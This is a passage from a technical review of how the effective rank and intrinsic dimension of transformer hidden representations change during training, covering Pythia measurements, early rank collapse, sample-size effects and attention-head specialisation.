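The intrinsic dimension dropped sharply before about step 1,000 in the three model sizes that Lee and colleagues followed (410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters). Afterwards it became much higher in some layers than in others. The PCA count also changed abruptly at about the same step. On The Pile, both measures dipped slightly before step 1,000. The early drop therefore appears in a nonlinear measure as well as in the linear ones, on two kinds of text.

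Lee and colleagues also tried the participation ratio and set it aside because it came out lower than the intrinsic dimension. They considered this impossible, since a surface cannot have more dimensions than the flat space that contains it. But the participation ratio doesn't estimate the dimension of that whole space. A flat ten-dimensional cloud with variance 100 along one axis and 1 along each of the other nine has an intrinsic dimension of 10 and a participation ratio of 1.2. Lee and colleagues found that the directions counted by the participation ratio covered only 60% to 80% of the variance. A low value therefore reflects a few dominant directions rather than a failed measurement.

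### An early rise or an early drop?

*The Shape of Learning* also used TwoNN on a Pythia model, with 2.8 billion parameters, and on Bloom and TinyLlama models. It found that intrinsic dimension rose early in training and declined later. The early rise looks like the opposite of the early drop that Lee and colleagues found.

The timing of the first measurements could explain the disagreement. Pythia's learning rate rises over the first 3 billion of its 300 billion training tokens, or about 1,430 steps, and the drop in intrinsic dimension ends by about step 1,000. If a study has no checkpoints between the random weights and that step, its trained curve starts near the bottom, and the recovery looks like an initial rise. If TwoNN on Wikipedia text also rose between steps 1 and 512, the conflict would be real. Anyone can check this with the public checkpoints.

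The two studies also differ in what they average. *The Shape of Learning* used vectors from Wikipedia text and averaged the intrinsic dimension over all layers, while Lee and colleagues plotted each layer separately and used the last token of short sentences. After step 1,000 some layers diverged from others, so the average could rise while the intrinsic dimension of several layers fell.

In *The Shape of Learning*, two measures also changed differently during training in the same models. In Pythia-2.8B and Bloom-3B, the share of variance along the leading direction of the centred vectors grew and then levelled off. This share is one over the stable rank, so the stable rank fell and then stayed flat, while the average intrinsic dimension rose and then fell.

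### Tokens, documents, layers and texts

The covariance matrix of tokens pooled from many documents is the sum of the average covariance within documents and the covariance of the document means. Its rank can be much higher than the rank within any one document. If each of 100 documents varies along ten directions of its own, the rank within a document is 10 and the pooled rank is 1,000. Training could also reduce the variation within documents while moving the documents further apart. The within-document ranks of Song and colleagues reflect only the first of these changes, while the last-token sample of Li and colleagues also reflects differences in the final word.

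Pooling can also hide changes in one kind of token, so *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* recommends computing the rank separately for prompts, early and late parts of responses, reasoning and refusals. If late response tokens are a tenth of the sample, their vectors could become nearly identical with little effect on the pooled rank.

Whether effective rank recovers can depend on which layer is measured. Once Billa's small models had learned modular arithmetic, the middle layers regained rank, but the last layer, where the collapse had been deepest, stayed compressed. Someone who measured only the last layer would report a lasting fall. This may be specific to small networks that learn a few narrow tasks, since Li and colleagues saw a recovery throughout much larger language models.

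The choice of text affects how high the rank is, how far it first drops and when the late decline happens. Billa measured Pythia on seven sets of inputs. At all three model sizes, random passages from The Pile gave the highest rank, and the arithmetic and in-context-learning prompts gave the lowest. On every set, the rank fell by 50% to 90% and reached its minimum between steps 32 and 256, which is strong evidence that the early drop occurs regardless of the text.

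The later part of the curve varies more between inputs. On an additional set of logical deduction puzzles, Pythia-2.8B reached a minimum of 7.8 at step 32, recovered by step 1,000 and then declined gradually for the rest of training. On Pile passages, the late decline came only after step 100,000. In one model, the switch from expansion to compression may therefore come tens of thousands of steps earlier on one kind of text than on another.

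Effective rank is also harder to interpret on texts that the model never trained on. On Lee and colleagues' artificial sentences, the PCA count grew about half as fast with width as it did on The Pile. A model may place unfamiliar inputs in a small part of the space that it uses for ordinary text. If rank falls on such inputs, the model could have become worse at telling them apart or learned that their differences don't matter, and rank alone cannot show which.

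### Shared directions and oversized tokens

Some reports of collapse concern the similarity between hidden vectors, not their rank. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to add neighboring numbers in a sequence. Early in training, but not at initialization, the hidden vectors at different output positions were nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. They separated again as the model learned the task. Gopalani and Hu found the same effect early in the pretraining of Pythia and OLMo models.

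They computed the similarity from the raw vectors. Studies of rank usually centre the vectors first, and the difference matters. Suppose every token's vector is the sum of a shared vector with squared length s and an individual part with total variance v, at right angles to the shared one. The average cosine similarity between two tokens is then about

s / (s + v)

If the shared vector's squared length s is 19 times the individual parts' average squared length v, the similarity is 0.95. Centring removes the shared vector, so if the individual parts spread evenly over 100 directions, the centred effective rank is 100 by every measure, whether s is zero or very large. Without centring, the shared vector is one direction holding 95% of the total, and the entropy rank on eigenvalues is about 1.5.

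Vectors can also have a rank of 1 and an average similarity near zero, if they lie along a single line with half on each side of zero. A study that reports near-parallel vectors has therefore not established low centred rank, and vice versa. Gopalani and Hu's 0.95 is not comparable with the 0.11 that Song and colleagues' formula gives for tokens of one document, because Song and colleagues subtracted the average vector of the other documents.

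A few tokens with very large vectors can distort the effective rank even after centring. These tokens are often at the start of a passage and act as attention sinks, meaning that many attention heads put most of their weight on them when no other token is useful. Large values remain common in recent models. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found them in 20 of 24 models, counting a vector if it had an entry that was above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median entry in the same vector. The largest entries ranged from about 120 in one model to about 700,000 in another.

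These values can also grow during training. In four checkpoints of Ling-mini, Chen and colleagues found that the peak rose by 34%, from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion. Such growth could lower the measured rank even if most tokens stayed the same. Suppose ordinary tokens vary evenly over 100 directions, and one token in 1,000 has a vector 20 times as long as the typical one, always in the same additional direction. The outliers then hold 29% of the variance, and the participation ratio is 11.5 instead of 100. If the outliers grow by 34% and the other 999 tokens in 1,000 do not change, the participation ratio falls by about half, to 5.6.

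The exclusions that Song and colleagues made guard against this. Measuring only the last token avoids sinks at the start of the text, but a few coordinates with outsized values can still distort the result. Lee and colleagues found that, because of such coordinates, fewer than 50 components covered 99% of the variance on shuffled sentences in the middle layers of Pythia-160M. Raising the threshold to 99.9% reduced the effect. The PCA count is normally very sensitive to weak directions, but it leaves out almost all of them when a handful of coordinates hold nearly all the variance.

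### How many vectors are enough?

The measured rank is too low if there are too few texts, even if they are perfectly chosen. The error is easy to derive for isotropic data, where all d coordinates are independent and have variance 1. The true covariance matrix is then the identity, so the true participation ratio is d. In a covariance matrix computed from M vectors, the diagonal entries are still close to 1, but each off-diagonal entry has a typical size of 1/√M instead of 0, so its square is about 1/M.

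The participation ratio is the squared sum of the diagonal entries over the sum of all squared entries. The numerator is about d². The diagonal contributes about d to the denominator, and the roughly d² other entries contribute about d²/M. So

measured participation ratio ≈ d² / (d + d²/M) = d / (1 + d/M)

With a width of 4,096 and 15,000 vectors, the effective rank comes out at about 3,200. That is more than a fifth below the width, even though there are almost four times as many vectors as dimensions.

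Real spectra are far from isotropic, and this usually makes the error harmless for the participation ratio. For independent, normally distributed vectors with any spectrum, the approximation becomes

1 / measured ≈ 1 / true + 1 / M

The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on the sample size relative to the true participation ratio, not relative to the width. A true value of 117 measured with 15,000 vectors comes out as 116.

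Participation ratios estimated from a single document can be too low. Song and colleagues had at most 2,031 usable tokens per document in Pythia. If these were independent, true ratios of 79 and 27 would be measured as 76 and 27. But neighboring tokens resemble one another, and if 2,000 tokens carried only as much information as 200 independent ones, the measured ratios would be 57 and 24. The error flattens the curve because it lowers high ranks by a larger proportion than low ones, but it doesn't turn a rise into a fall if the effective number of samples stays the same throughout training.

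Skewed spectra offer less protection against small samples for measures that depend on weak directions, such as the PCA count and the entropy rank on singular values. Estimating those directions requires several times as many vectors as the model has dimensions. Lee and colleagues used 10,000 sentences, only about twice the width of the largest Pythia model, so they probably undercounted its weak directions, and the true growth with width may be steeper than they found.

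The number of vectors also limits the rank, because M centred vectors have a rank of at most M − 1. Billa's smallest set for Pythia has 16 prompts, which allow a rank of at most 15 if each supplies one vector. Billa found a rank of 520 for Pythia-2.8B on 200 Pile passages. That measurement must have used several tokens per passage, since one vector from each would allow a rank of at most 199.

### Comparing models of different widths

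*Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) divides the effective rank by the width to compare small and large models, and calls the result the proportional effective rank. It measures this for the weights and gradients of five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using the entropy rank on singular values. The weights that write to the residual stream used a slightly larger fraction of their dimensions in the larger models. This fraction settled early in training in the larger models but kept falling in the smaller ones. These are ranks of weights, so they don't show whether activations in small models follow the same course.

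Whether to divide the effective rank of activations by the width depends on the measure. The PCA count grows in proportion to width, so dividing it by width gives roughly the same fraction in every model. A participation ratio of 117, typical of the trained models that Song and colleagues measured, is 7.6% of the width of the narrowest model and 2.3% of the width of the widest. Dividing therefore suggests that activations are less varied in wider models, which the undivided number does not show. Width is constant within a training run, so dividing by it cannot turn a rise into a fall.

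### The Pythia studies side by side

Studies of Pythia find that activation rank drops early, whichever measure they use, provided that their checkpoints start early enough. The only exception is *The Shape of Learning*, which may have taken its first measurement too late to detect the drop. The choice of measure has a much larger effect on the level of the rank and on the size and timing of the late fall. The ranks in the table are for hidden representations unless otherwise noted.

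| Study | Pythia sizes | Measure | Inputs | Earliest trained checkpoint | Direction found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 160M to 12B | Entropy rank on eigenvalues; decay exponent | Last token of 15,000 web passages | During warmup | Drop, recovery, late fall |
| Song and colleagues | 1.4B | Participation ratio | Tokens within each of 96 long documents, outliers removed | Step 64 | Drop, recovery, late fall |
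| Billa | 160M, 410M, 2.8B | Entropy rank on singular values | Seven sets of 16 to 200 prompts or passages | By step 32 | Drop, partial recovery; late fall in 2.8B |
| Lee and colleagues | 410M, 1.4B, 6.9B | TwoNN; PCA count at 99% | Last token of 17-word sequences | Before step 1,000 | Sharp drop, then layers spread apart |
| *The Shape of Learning* | 2.8B | TwoNN, averaged over layers | Wikipedia text | Unclear | Rise, then decline |
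| Gopalani and Hu | 14M to 2.8B | Cosine similarity without centring (not a rank) | Tokens that the model generated | Early pretraining | Vectors nearly parallel early on |
| Diehl Martinez and colleagues | 70M to 2.8B | Entropy rank of weights, divided by width | None | Step 1 | Steady in large models, falling in small ones |

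## Why rank collapses in the first steps

The early drop in rank could come from the starting weights or from learning. An untrained transformer may already turn the tokens of a passage into nearly identical vectors, because its layers mix them at random. Or the vectors may start out varied and become similar when the first updates change the weights. Researchers use the word "collapse" for both, so it is easy to wrongly cite a theorem about untrained networks to explain a drop at step 50.

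### Attention without skip connections

*Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) studies networks built only from attention layers, with no feed-forward layers or skip connections. Skip connections add a layer's input to its output, so without them each layer's output replaces the previous vectors. If the weights are not too large, all the tokens of a passage converge to the same vector as depth grows, and the table of vectors approaches rank one.

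The convergence is extremely fast. Split each token's vector into a part that all the tokens share and an individual part of size r. Softmax ignores any amount that it finds in every score of a row, so two tokens can have different attention patterns only through the product of two individual parts, one from the query and one from the key. The head then applies these patterns to the tokens' vectors, where again only the individual parts make a difference. Three factors of r multiply together, which gives

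r after a layer ≤ c r³

where c depends on the weights. If c is 1 and r starts at 0.5, then r is at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three.

Dong and colleagues also removed the skip connections from the language models BERT, Albert and XLNet and ran 128-token excerpts through them. The token representations quickly became alike in all three, with both random and trained weights.

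Skip connections counter the collapse because they let the original vectors bypass every attention layer and reach the top of the network. Dong and colleagues proved that, with skip connections, infinitely many weight settings preserve the differences between tokens at any depth, but this does not guarantee that typical random weights will. In their analysis, feed-forward layers help less, slowing the convergence if they amplify differences between their inputs. Layer normalization, which shifts and rescales each token's vector, does not help.

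### How far skip connections help

Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, showed that ordinary skip connections only delay the alignment. They assumed that each token attends equally to all the others, and they left out normalization and the nonlinear function in the feed-forward layers. For n tokens that start at right angles with equal lengths, their formulas reduce to an average cosine similarity of

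ρ = (G − 1) / (G − 1 + n), with G = (1 + α²)^L

where L is the number of layers and α is the factor that multiplies each attention output before it joins the stream. With 100 tokens and α = 1, ρ is 0.39 after 6 layers and 0.98 after 12. If α is instead 1/√L, G never exceeds 2.72 and ρ stays below 0.02 at any depth.

Alignment slows learning because the query and key matrices can only learn from differences between tokens. If all the tokens are identical, any weighted average of them is the same, and the gradient for the queries and keys is zero. For random tokens with average similarity ρ, Noci and colleagues found that the squared gradient of the attention output with respect to the query matrix is proportional to (1 − ρ)². At a similarity of 0.95, it is 400 times smaller than for unrelated tokens. The squared gradient for the value matrix is proportional to 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the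 number of tokens, so with 100 tokens at the same similarity it is about 95 times larger than for unrelated tokens. An aligned network therefore learns its value matrix much more easily than its query and key matrices.

The scale of the initial weights also affects whether rank collapses. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, found that small query and key weights give nearly equal attention scores, so each token averages the whole passage and the tokens become alike. With large weights, each token attends to a few arbitrary others, so the tokens stay distinct but training becomes unstable. For unrelated token vectors of standard length in a passage of T tokens, the switch happens when the scores have a standard deviation of √(2 ln T), about 3.7 for 1,024 tokens. This threshold is exact only for infinitely long passages, and the change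 is more gradual in real ones.

Below that threshold, strong skip connections must preserve the differences. Giorlandino and Goldt computed which combinations of weight scale and skip strength should work for a 60-layer BERT. They then trained the model on TinyStories from two starting points in each regime. Runs that started in either collapsed regime failed to train, as the theory predicted.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) finds that longer passages also promote collapse, because the largest eigenvalue of a random softmax attention matrix is well above the second. It calls this collapse "in width", meaning the length of the passage, not of the vectors. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024), however, reports no collapse with a standard initialization and dropout, which zeroes random entries during training.

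### The bias of feed-forward layers

Feed-forward layers can also push vectors together. Many activation functions have a positive average output, including ReLU, which replaces negative entries with zero. Even unrelated inputs therefore produce outputs with a shared component. Everett (2026) calculated in *Transforming Rank* how this component builds up in untrained networks made only of feed-forward blocks. If each block had one matrix and wrote the ReLU output straight into the stream, the average outputs of any two blocks would have a correlation of 1/π, about 0.32. After 100 blocks, the sum of these averages would have about 33 times the squared length it would have if they were uncorrelated.

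The second matrix in a real feed-forward layer prevents most of this collapse, because it points each block's shared component in a different random direction. In Everett's simulations with 512 blocks of width 256, the effective rank of the stream collapsed with one matrix per block but stayed near half the width with two. Everett did not centre the vectors, so these figures include the shared direction.

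A low starting rank did not always prevent learning. The representations in Everett's one-matrix networks started with an effective rank of around two, but with normalization to control the length of the vectors, these networks came within a percentage point of the two-matrix networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 image classification. CIFAR-10 is an easy task, so a low starting rank might hurt a language model more.

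Some bias remains in complete transformers with two matrices per feed-forward layer. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random token sequences into untrained GPT-2-style models. In one with 1.2 billion parameters and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the same token was the top prediction for 10.2% of the sequences. The hidden vectors of different sequences had contracted toward a direction that depended only on the random starting weights. Feed-forward layers caused this contraction, and attention strengthened it. In a small LLaMA-2-style model, however, no token was the top prediction for more than 0.09% of the sequences, so the strength of this bias depends heavily on the architecture.

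### Measurements of 156 untrained networks

Song and colleagues tested the role of the starting weights on a larger scale. They replaced the weights inside the layers of eight trained language models with random numbers, whose standard deviation ranged from 0.005 to 1. In each of the resulting 156 networks, they tracked the participation ratio within documents and the separation between documents from layer to layer.

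With small weights, most networks collapsed, meaning that each document's tokens varied along few directions while the documents moved far apart. With large weights, most ended in what Song and colleagues call noise, where tokens spread over many directions and the documents became hard to tell apart. Of the networks tested, 58 collapsed, 90 ended in noise and 8 ended in the region that trained models occupy. These counts depend on which scales the team sampled, so they don't show how likely a real model is to start out collapsed.

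When only the weight matrices were random, the crossover lay between standard deviations of 0.014 and 0.04, a range that includes the common default of 0.02. An ordinary transformer may therefore start close to the crossover, where small differences in architecture determine which side it is on. Networks with the default scale were typically a factor of 24 from their group's average position, compared with a factor of 1.2 for the trained models.

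Most of the real training runs that researchers have followed did not start with collapsed rank. In the Pythia models and in the randomly initialized forecasting model of Roger and colleagues, rank started high and fell only once training began. The starting weights may affect how far rank falls, but they cannot fully explain the collapse.

### A collapse that training produces

Gopalani and Hu reproduced this order of events in a model too small for rank to collapse with depth. Their main task was a moving-window sum. The model reads 16 random numbers between 1 and 16 and a separator, then writes 16 answers. The first answer copies the first number, and each later answer is the sum of the number in that position and the one before it, minus 17 if the sum is 17 or more. For example, 5, 14, 6 gives 5, 2, 3.

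Gopalani and Hu trained a model with one layer and one attention head on 256 new sequences per step, using Adam with a constant learning rate. Its attention used the raw scores without softmax, so vanishing softmax gradients cannot explain slow learning.

The error plateaued while the model got little more than the first answer right, then dropped suddenly. The average cosine similarity between the hidden vectors, excluding the first output position, peaked at about 0.95 within tens of steps. The outputs became repetitive at the same time, and by about step 50, some 80% of answers matched the next one.

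The attention head was already improving during the plateau. The share of its attention on the correct input numbers rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8. It clearly rose between steps 50 and 150, when the error hardly changed. The vectors became less parallel as this share grew.

Gopalani and Hu traced the collapse to the attention layer by comparing the residual stream before and after it. The vectors just before the layer did not become parallel, but those just after it did, and they quickly grew longer. The layer was therefore adding a large vector that was nearly the same at every position. The collapse also appeared in models with up to six layers, where it was strongest near the output, in models with several heads or softmax attention, and in models trained with plain gradient descent.

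### Changing attention during training

Gopalani and Hu ran two interventions to test whether attention caused the collapse. In one, they multiplied the attention weights on the correct input positions by a constant. In the other, they copied some components from a fully trained model, held them fixed and trained the rest from random weights.

| Change to the model | Average cosine similarity | Plateau in the error |
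|---|---|---|
| None | Peaks at about 0.95 | Long |
| Correct attention weights × 10 from the start | Peaks at about 0.6, very briefly | Shorter |
| Correct attention weights × 0.2 or 0.5 | Stays high for longer | Longer |
| Learned embeddings, queries and keys | Rises to about 0.45 | None to speak of |
| Learned embeddings and all four attention matrices | Rises to about 0.15 | None to speak of |
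| Learned feed-forward layer | Collapse remains | Remains |
| Learned embeddings and output layer | Collapse remains | Remains |

Multiplying the correct weights by 10 at step 25, 50 or 75 also made the similarity fall at once, so the intervention works even after the collapse has begun. The runs with learned attention also had learned embeddings, but embeddings alone did not help (last row), so the attention matrices must have made the difference. The gap between 0.45 and 0.15 shows that the value and output matrices contribute, not only the attention pattern.

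These are the strongest causal results on the early collapse. They show that good attention prevents it, but not why it starts, which Gopalani and Hu leave as an open question. The interventions also use a task's known correct attention pattern, and natural language has no single correct pattern.

### The same effect in language models

Gopalani and Hu next looked for the collapse in Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They had each checkpoint generate eight tokens for each of 100 school science questions and compared the last-layer vectors of those tokens. The average cosine similarity was between 0.4 and 0.65 at initialization and rose above 0.9 in every model within a few training steps.

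In OLMo-2 7B, the similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to about 0.43 by step 600. Because this model has a checkpoint at step 150, the early gap in its record is a little shorter than for the OLMo-2 family in general.

The starting values of 0.4 to 0.65 suggest that random weights already produce some of the alignment, which is consistent with the measurements on GPT-2-style models. Alignment then rises during training, but part of that rise may come from the test itself. Many of the early outputs were one token repeated, such as a line break, and a model tends to produce similar vectors for a token that it reads several times in a row. Random sampling gave similar results, but a model that strongly favors a few tokens also repeats itself when sampled. Billa, Song and Li and their colleagues avoided this problem by using fixed texts and still measured drops in rank, so repetition does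 not fully explain the early change.

### Attention, token frequencies or the learning rate

One explanation for the learned collapse is that attention is slow to learn. Until a head picks out the relevant tokens, the model has little basis for predicting different things at different positions. Unfocused attention also makes the head's outputs at neighboring positions similar. If a head averaged all the tokens so far, and their vectors were unrelated and equal in length, its outputs at the 20th and 21st tokens would have a cosine similarity of √(20/21), about 0.98, but its outputs at the 18th and 32nd would have a similarity of only 0.75. Averaging alone would therefore not produce the 0.95 that Gopalani and Hu measured across all positions, and their head did not compute a true average. The updates must also have strengthened a shared direction.

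Noci and colleagues showed that in untrained networks, the queries and keys receive weak gradients once the vectors are parallel. The same effect could prolong the collapse during training. This would fit the longer plateau that Gopalani and Hu saw with softmax attention, but nobody has measured how much of the delay it explains.

Another explanation is that the model fits the most frequent tokens first. A model that has learned only how often each token occurs makes the same prediction everywhere, and identical predictions require no variation between hidden vectors. In the toy model of Li and colleagues, frequent classes separate first even though the model has no attention, so attention is not the only possible source of early low rank.

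The moving-window sum tests this idea because its answers are almost equally frequent. For each answer after the first, 0 is correct in 6.25% of cases and each other number in 5.86%. The vectors still become parallel, so skewed frequencies are not necessary for this to happen. A broader version of the explanation remains possible, in which the model first learns the average distribution of the answers, whatever its shape. A related task, where every answer repeats the first input number, supports that version. One update on that task brought the average similarity to about 0.5, and the error showed no plateau.

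Neither explanation fully accounts for the drop in centred rank, since centring removes a vector that all positions share. For centred rank to fall, the remaining differences between tokens must also concentrate in fewer directions. This could happen if the first few useful distinctions outgrow the random variation, as in the two-mode network described earlier. Early attention and token frequencies could both influence which distinctions grow first.

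The learning-rate ramp, the gradual rise in the learning rate at the start of training, is the weakest candidate as a sole cause. Gopalani and Hu found the collapse with a constant learning rate. In Pythia, rank had begun to recover by step 512, while the learning rate was still rising, so the end of the ramp cannot have ended the collapse. A ramp could still change how far rank falls and how many steps that takes.

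An experiment on a small language model could separate these causes by varying them independently. To remove slow attention learning, researchers could record a fully trained copy's attention patterns on each training text and impose them from step 0. Copying only its attention matrices would work less well, because those in later layers would receive unfamiliar inputs from untrained feed-forward layers. So that the model need not learn token frequencies, researchers could add the logarithm of each token's frequency to its output score. Frequent tokens would still dominate the gradients, so further runs on artificial text with equally common tokens would be useful. Finally, half of the runs could use a constant learning rate.

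If slow attention is the main cause, the imposed patterns should nearly remove the collapse even with natural frequencies and a ramp. If the frequencies are the main cause, the collapse should persist under the imposed patterns and shrink when the output scores already contain the frequencies. Each combination would need several runs with different random starting weights, because the default scale is so close to the border between collapse and noise. The experiment would have to measure both cosine similarity and centred rank on fixed texts at every step up to about 500.

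## How rank relates to the specialisation of attention heads

The heads of an untrained transformer differ only in their random weights, but during training some come to do jobs that others do not. This specialisation might raise the rank of the hidden representations, since heads with different jobs could add different information to the residual stream. It might also lower the rank, if specialised heads write into overlapping directions or a few heads come to dominate. Gopalani and Hu saw hidden vectors separate as attention improved, but their main model had a single head, so it could not show what happens when several heads divide the work.

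### Recognizing a specialized head

The best-known specialized head is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measured how closely the heads of 12 language models match this description. They gave the models 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens. At each token of the second copy, an induction head should attend to the token that followed the same token in the first copy. A head's induction score is the share of its attention that goes there, averaged over 1,000 sequences. Because the tokens are random, a head cannot score well by relying on regularities of language.

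An induction score detects only one job, but ablation can measure a head's importance without a guess about what the head does. Researchers replace the head's output with its average over many texts and measure how much worse the model performs. Yin and Steinhardt found that ablating the strongest induction heads made models worse at learning a task from examples in the prompt. But some of those heads were also function-vector heads, whose outputs encode which task the examples demonstrate. When they left the top 2% of function-vector heads intact, ablating induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters did about as much damage as ablating random heads. A head can therefore do a recognizable job that contributes little to the model's performance on a given task.

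Researchers can also compare heads with one another, for example by how similar their attention patterns are on the same text. However, dissimilar heads need not be specialized. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) analyzed a simplified attention layer and found that, with weak regularization and limited data, two heads can become different because they fit chance patterns in the training sample, not because either has found a feature that would help on new data.

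The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures the complexity of the whole model's solution by estimating how broad the region of low error around the current weights is. If the error stays low when the weights move a little in most directions, the region is broad and the LLC is small. A falling LLC during training suggests that the model has reorganized into a simpler solution, which sometimes happens when heads divide up a task.

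Rank depends on the directions in which heads write, and none of these measures captures those directions. Whether two heads attend to the same tokens does not determine whether they write along the same directions.

### From one shared pattern to several

In small models, heads often learn the same thing first and specialise later. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* describes this on a task where three groups of four earlier tokens have unequal influence. At step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the most influential group. By step 300, one head had moved to the second group, while the other two stayed and made up for its missing contribution. At step 1,000, each head attended to a different group.

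The heads can only diverge if they start out different. Two heads with the same weights receive the same gradient, so every update leaves them identical. When all the attention matrices started at exactly zero, the model learned the most influential pattern and never progressed to the others.

Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, calculated how long the separation takes in a model they could solve. Each sequence has ten tokens, each a vector of D random numbers, and the attention layer must pick out the one token that also contains a signal. Part of the signal always points in the same direction, while another part flips sign at random between sequences. Any head can use the constant part, but using the flipping part requires different heads for the two signs.

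Both heads align with the constant part almost at once, because the gradient points toward it from the start. The flipping part averages to zero, so at first it gives the heads no overall push. Their random starting weights have a tiny alignment with it, of about 1/√D, which grows exponentially. If it grows as e^(ct), it reaches a noticeable size after a time of about

t = ln(D) / 2c

With D = 10,000, the heads began to learn the constant part after about 1 unit of time and separated after about 10. Sagitova and colleagues also note that many heads in trained transformers stay redundant, so the separation is often incomplete.

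More training data can produce additional specialised heads, even when training time is not the limiting factor. Catteau and colleagues trained small BERT models on fixed collections of sentences from books and Wikipedia, and looked for syntactic heads, whose attention links a word to the word it depends on grammatically. These heads appeared abruptly once the collection passed a certain range of sizes. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues reported in 2024 that the same structure emerges in BERT during training, together with a sharp drop in error.

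In the simplified model of Catteau and colleagues, heads recover the strongest feature first and weaker ones only as the dataset grows. The training time and the amount of data needed to recover the first feature are both inversely proportional to how steeply the error curves downward along that feature at the start. This holds for time in the limit of very small starting weights, and for data in the limit of strong regularization.

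Language models also seem to start from a common pattern. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, proved that early in training, the weights of a transformer without feed-forward layers stay close to simple statistics of the text, such as how often one token follows another. The formulas that predict the weights are the same for every layer. In Pythia-1.4B, which does have feed-forward layers, the attention weights closely matched the predicted statistics early on, except in the first layer, and then gradually moved away. Im and colleagues also compared individual heads in layers 2, 13 and 24, and those in layer 13 diverged from one another first.

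### Why specialization might raise rank

In BERT-Base and GPT-2 small, each layer has 12 heads, and each head writes into a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream. Together the heads can span all 768 dimensions if their subspaces are separate, but only 64 if they share one. Heads that start with one shared pattern and later diverge could therefore raise the number of dimensions they span from 64 toward 768.

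Im and colleagues' formulas suggest how this could affect the whole residual stream. If all layers initially compute nearly the same function of the text, they add nearly the same signal, which grows with each layer and takes up an increasing share of the variance, lowering the effective rank. Rank would then recover as heads and layers begin to add different signals. This mechanism is plausible, but Im and colleagues did not measure rank.

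Heads that write into separate subspaces add separate dimensions only if their signals also differ. Suppose three heads each write a signal of variance 1 along one direction. The table gives the participation ratio of their summed output under five arrangements. It also gives the ratio for a residual stream that receives this output and already varies along 100 other directions, with variance 1 in each.

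| What the three heads write | Variance along each principal direction | Participation ratio of the summed output | Participation ratio of the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same signal, same direction | 9 | 1 | 66 |
| Same signal, three directions at right angles | 3 | 1 | 97 |
| Two identical heads, one with its own signal and direction | 4, 1 | 1.47 | 94 |
| Three uncorrelated signals, three directions at right angles | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 103 |
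| As in the row above, but one head has four times the amplitude | 16, 1, 1 | 1.26 | 39 |

In the second row, the heads use three separate directions, but the three coordinates always rise and fall together, so the sum varies along a single line. Three uncorrelated signals along one direction would give the same two ratios, 1 and 97. The participation ratio is 3 only when the heads have both different signals and different directions.

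The last row is the most relevant to training. Its heads are as specialized as those in the row above, but their variances are 16, 1 and 1, so the participation ratio is 18² / 258 = 1.26. If three identical heads became specialized, the participation ratio of the stream would rise from 66 to 103 if they stayed balanced, but fall to 39 if one grew this strong. Specialization therefore raises the participation ratio only if the heads' outputs remain comparable in size.

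The entropy rank on singular values would barely differ between these cases. It is 100 for the stream with three identical heads, 103 with three balanced specialised heads and 101 with the unbalanced ones.

Heads can also specialize with little change in effective rank. In the task with three groups of tokens, the matrix that turns each group into prediction scores is a scaled orthogonal matrix, so it scales all directions equally. If the d possible tokens were independent and equally common, a model that had learned only the first pattern would spread its scores evenly over d − 1 directions. Once the model had learned all three patterns, the effective rank would be between d − 1 and d, although the heads would be doing three jobs instead of one.

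### Why specialization might lower rank

Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, argues that specialisation lowers the rank of an attention layer's summed output, because specialised heads write into increasingly similar subspaces. In this account, the feed-forward layer that follows has to restore the missing directions.

Cirrincione measures specialization by how asymmetric a head's attention scores are. The product of a head's query and key matrices, M, determines the score that one token gives another. If M is symmetric, swapping the two tokens leaves the score unchanged. The asymmetric part is Mₐ = (M − Mᵀ)/2, and the index is

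α = ‖Mₐ‖ / ‖M‖

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. The index is 0 for a symmetric head and 1 for a purely directional one. It describes each head on its own, so 12 directional heads with identical jobs would get the same scores as 12 with different jobs.

The three steps of the argument have very different support. Cirrincione first claims that the rank of the heads' summed output equals the dimension of the space their output subspaces span together. In general, that dimension is only an upper limit on the rank. In the second row of the table, the heads' output subspaces together span three dimensions, but the summed output has rank one.

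Cirrincione concludes that specialisation changes the orientation of each head's subspace but not its size. For almost all weights and inputs, the dimension of a head's output is the smaller of the head dimension and the rank of the input, whatever the value of α. Cirrincione treats this result as a correction of the preceding proposition, which states that a directional head writes into only two dimensions, so that 12 such heads contribute at most 24.

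Cirrincione conjectures that directional heads turn toward one another. The prediction that more specialized layers lose more rank depends on this conjecture.

Cirrincione tested whether the index correlates with the effective rank of the attention output in BERT-Base. A contraction should produce a negative correlation, but the result was weakly positive (r = 0.152, p = 0.068). Cirrincione calls this inconclusive because the index cannot detect whether subspaces align. The p-value is consistent with a sample of 144 heads, but the 12 heads in each layer share one attention output and therefore one rank. With at most 12 independent ranks, the evidence is even weaker than the p-value indicates.

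Cirrincione proposes a better test, which is to measure the principal angles between heads' output subspaces. The smallest principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. It is zero if the subspaces share a direction and 90 degrees if they are orthogonal. If the conjecture holds, the angles between directional heads should be smaller than those between symmetric heads.

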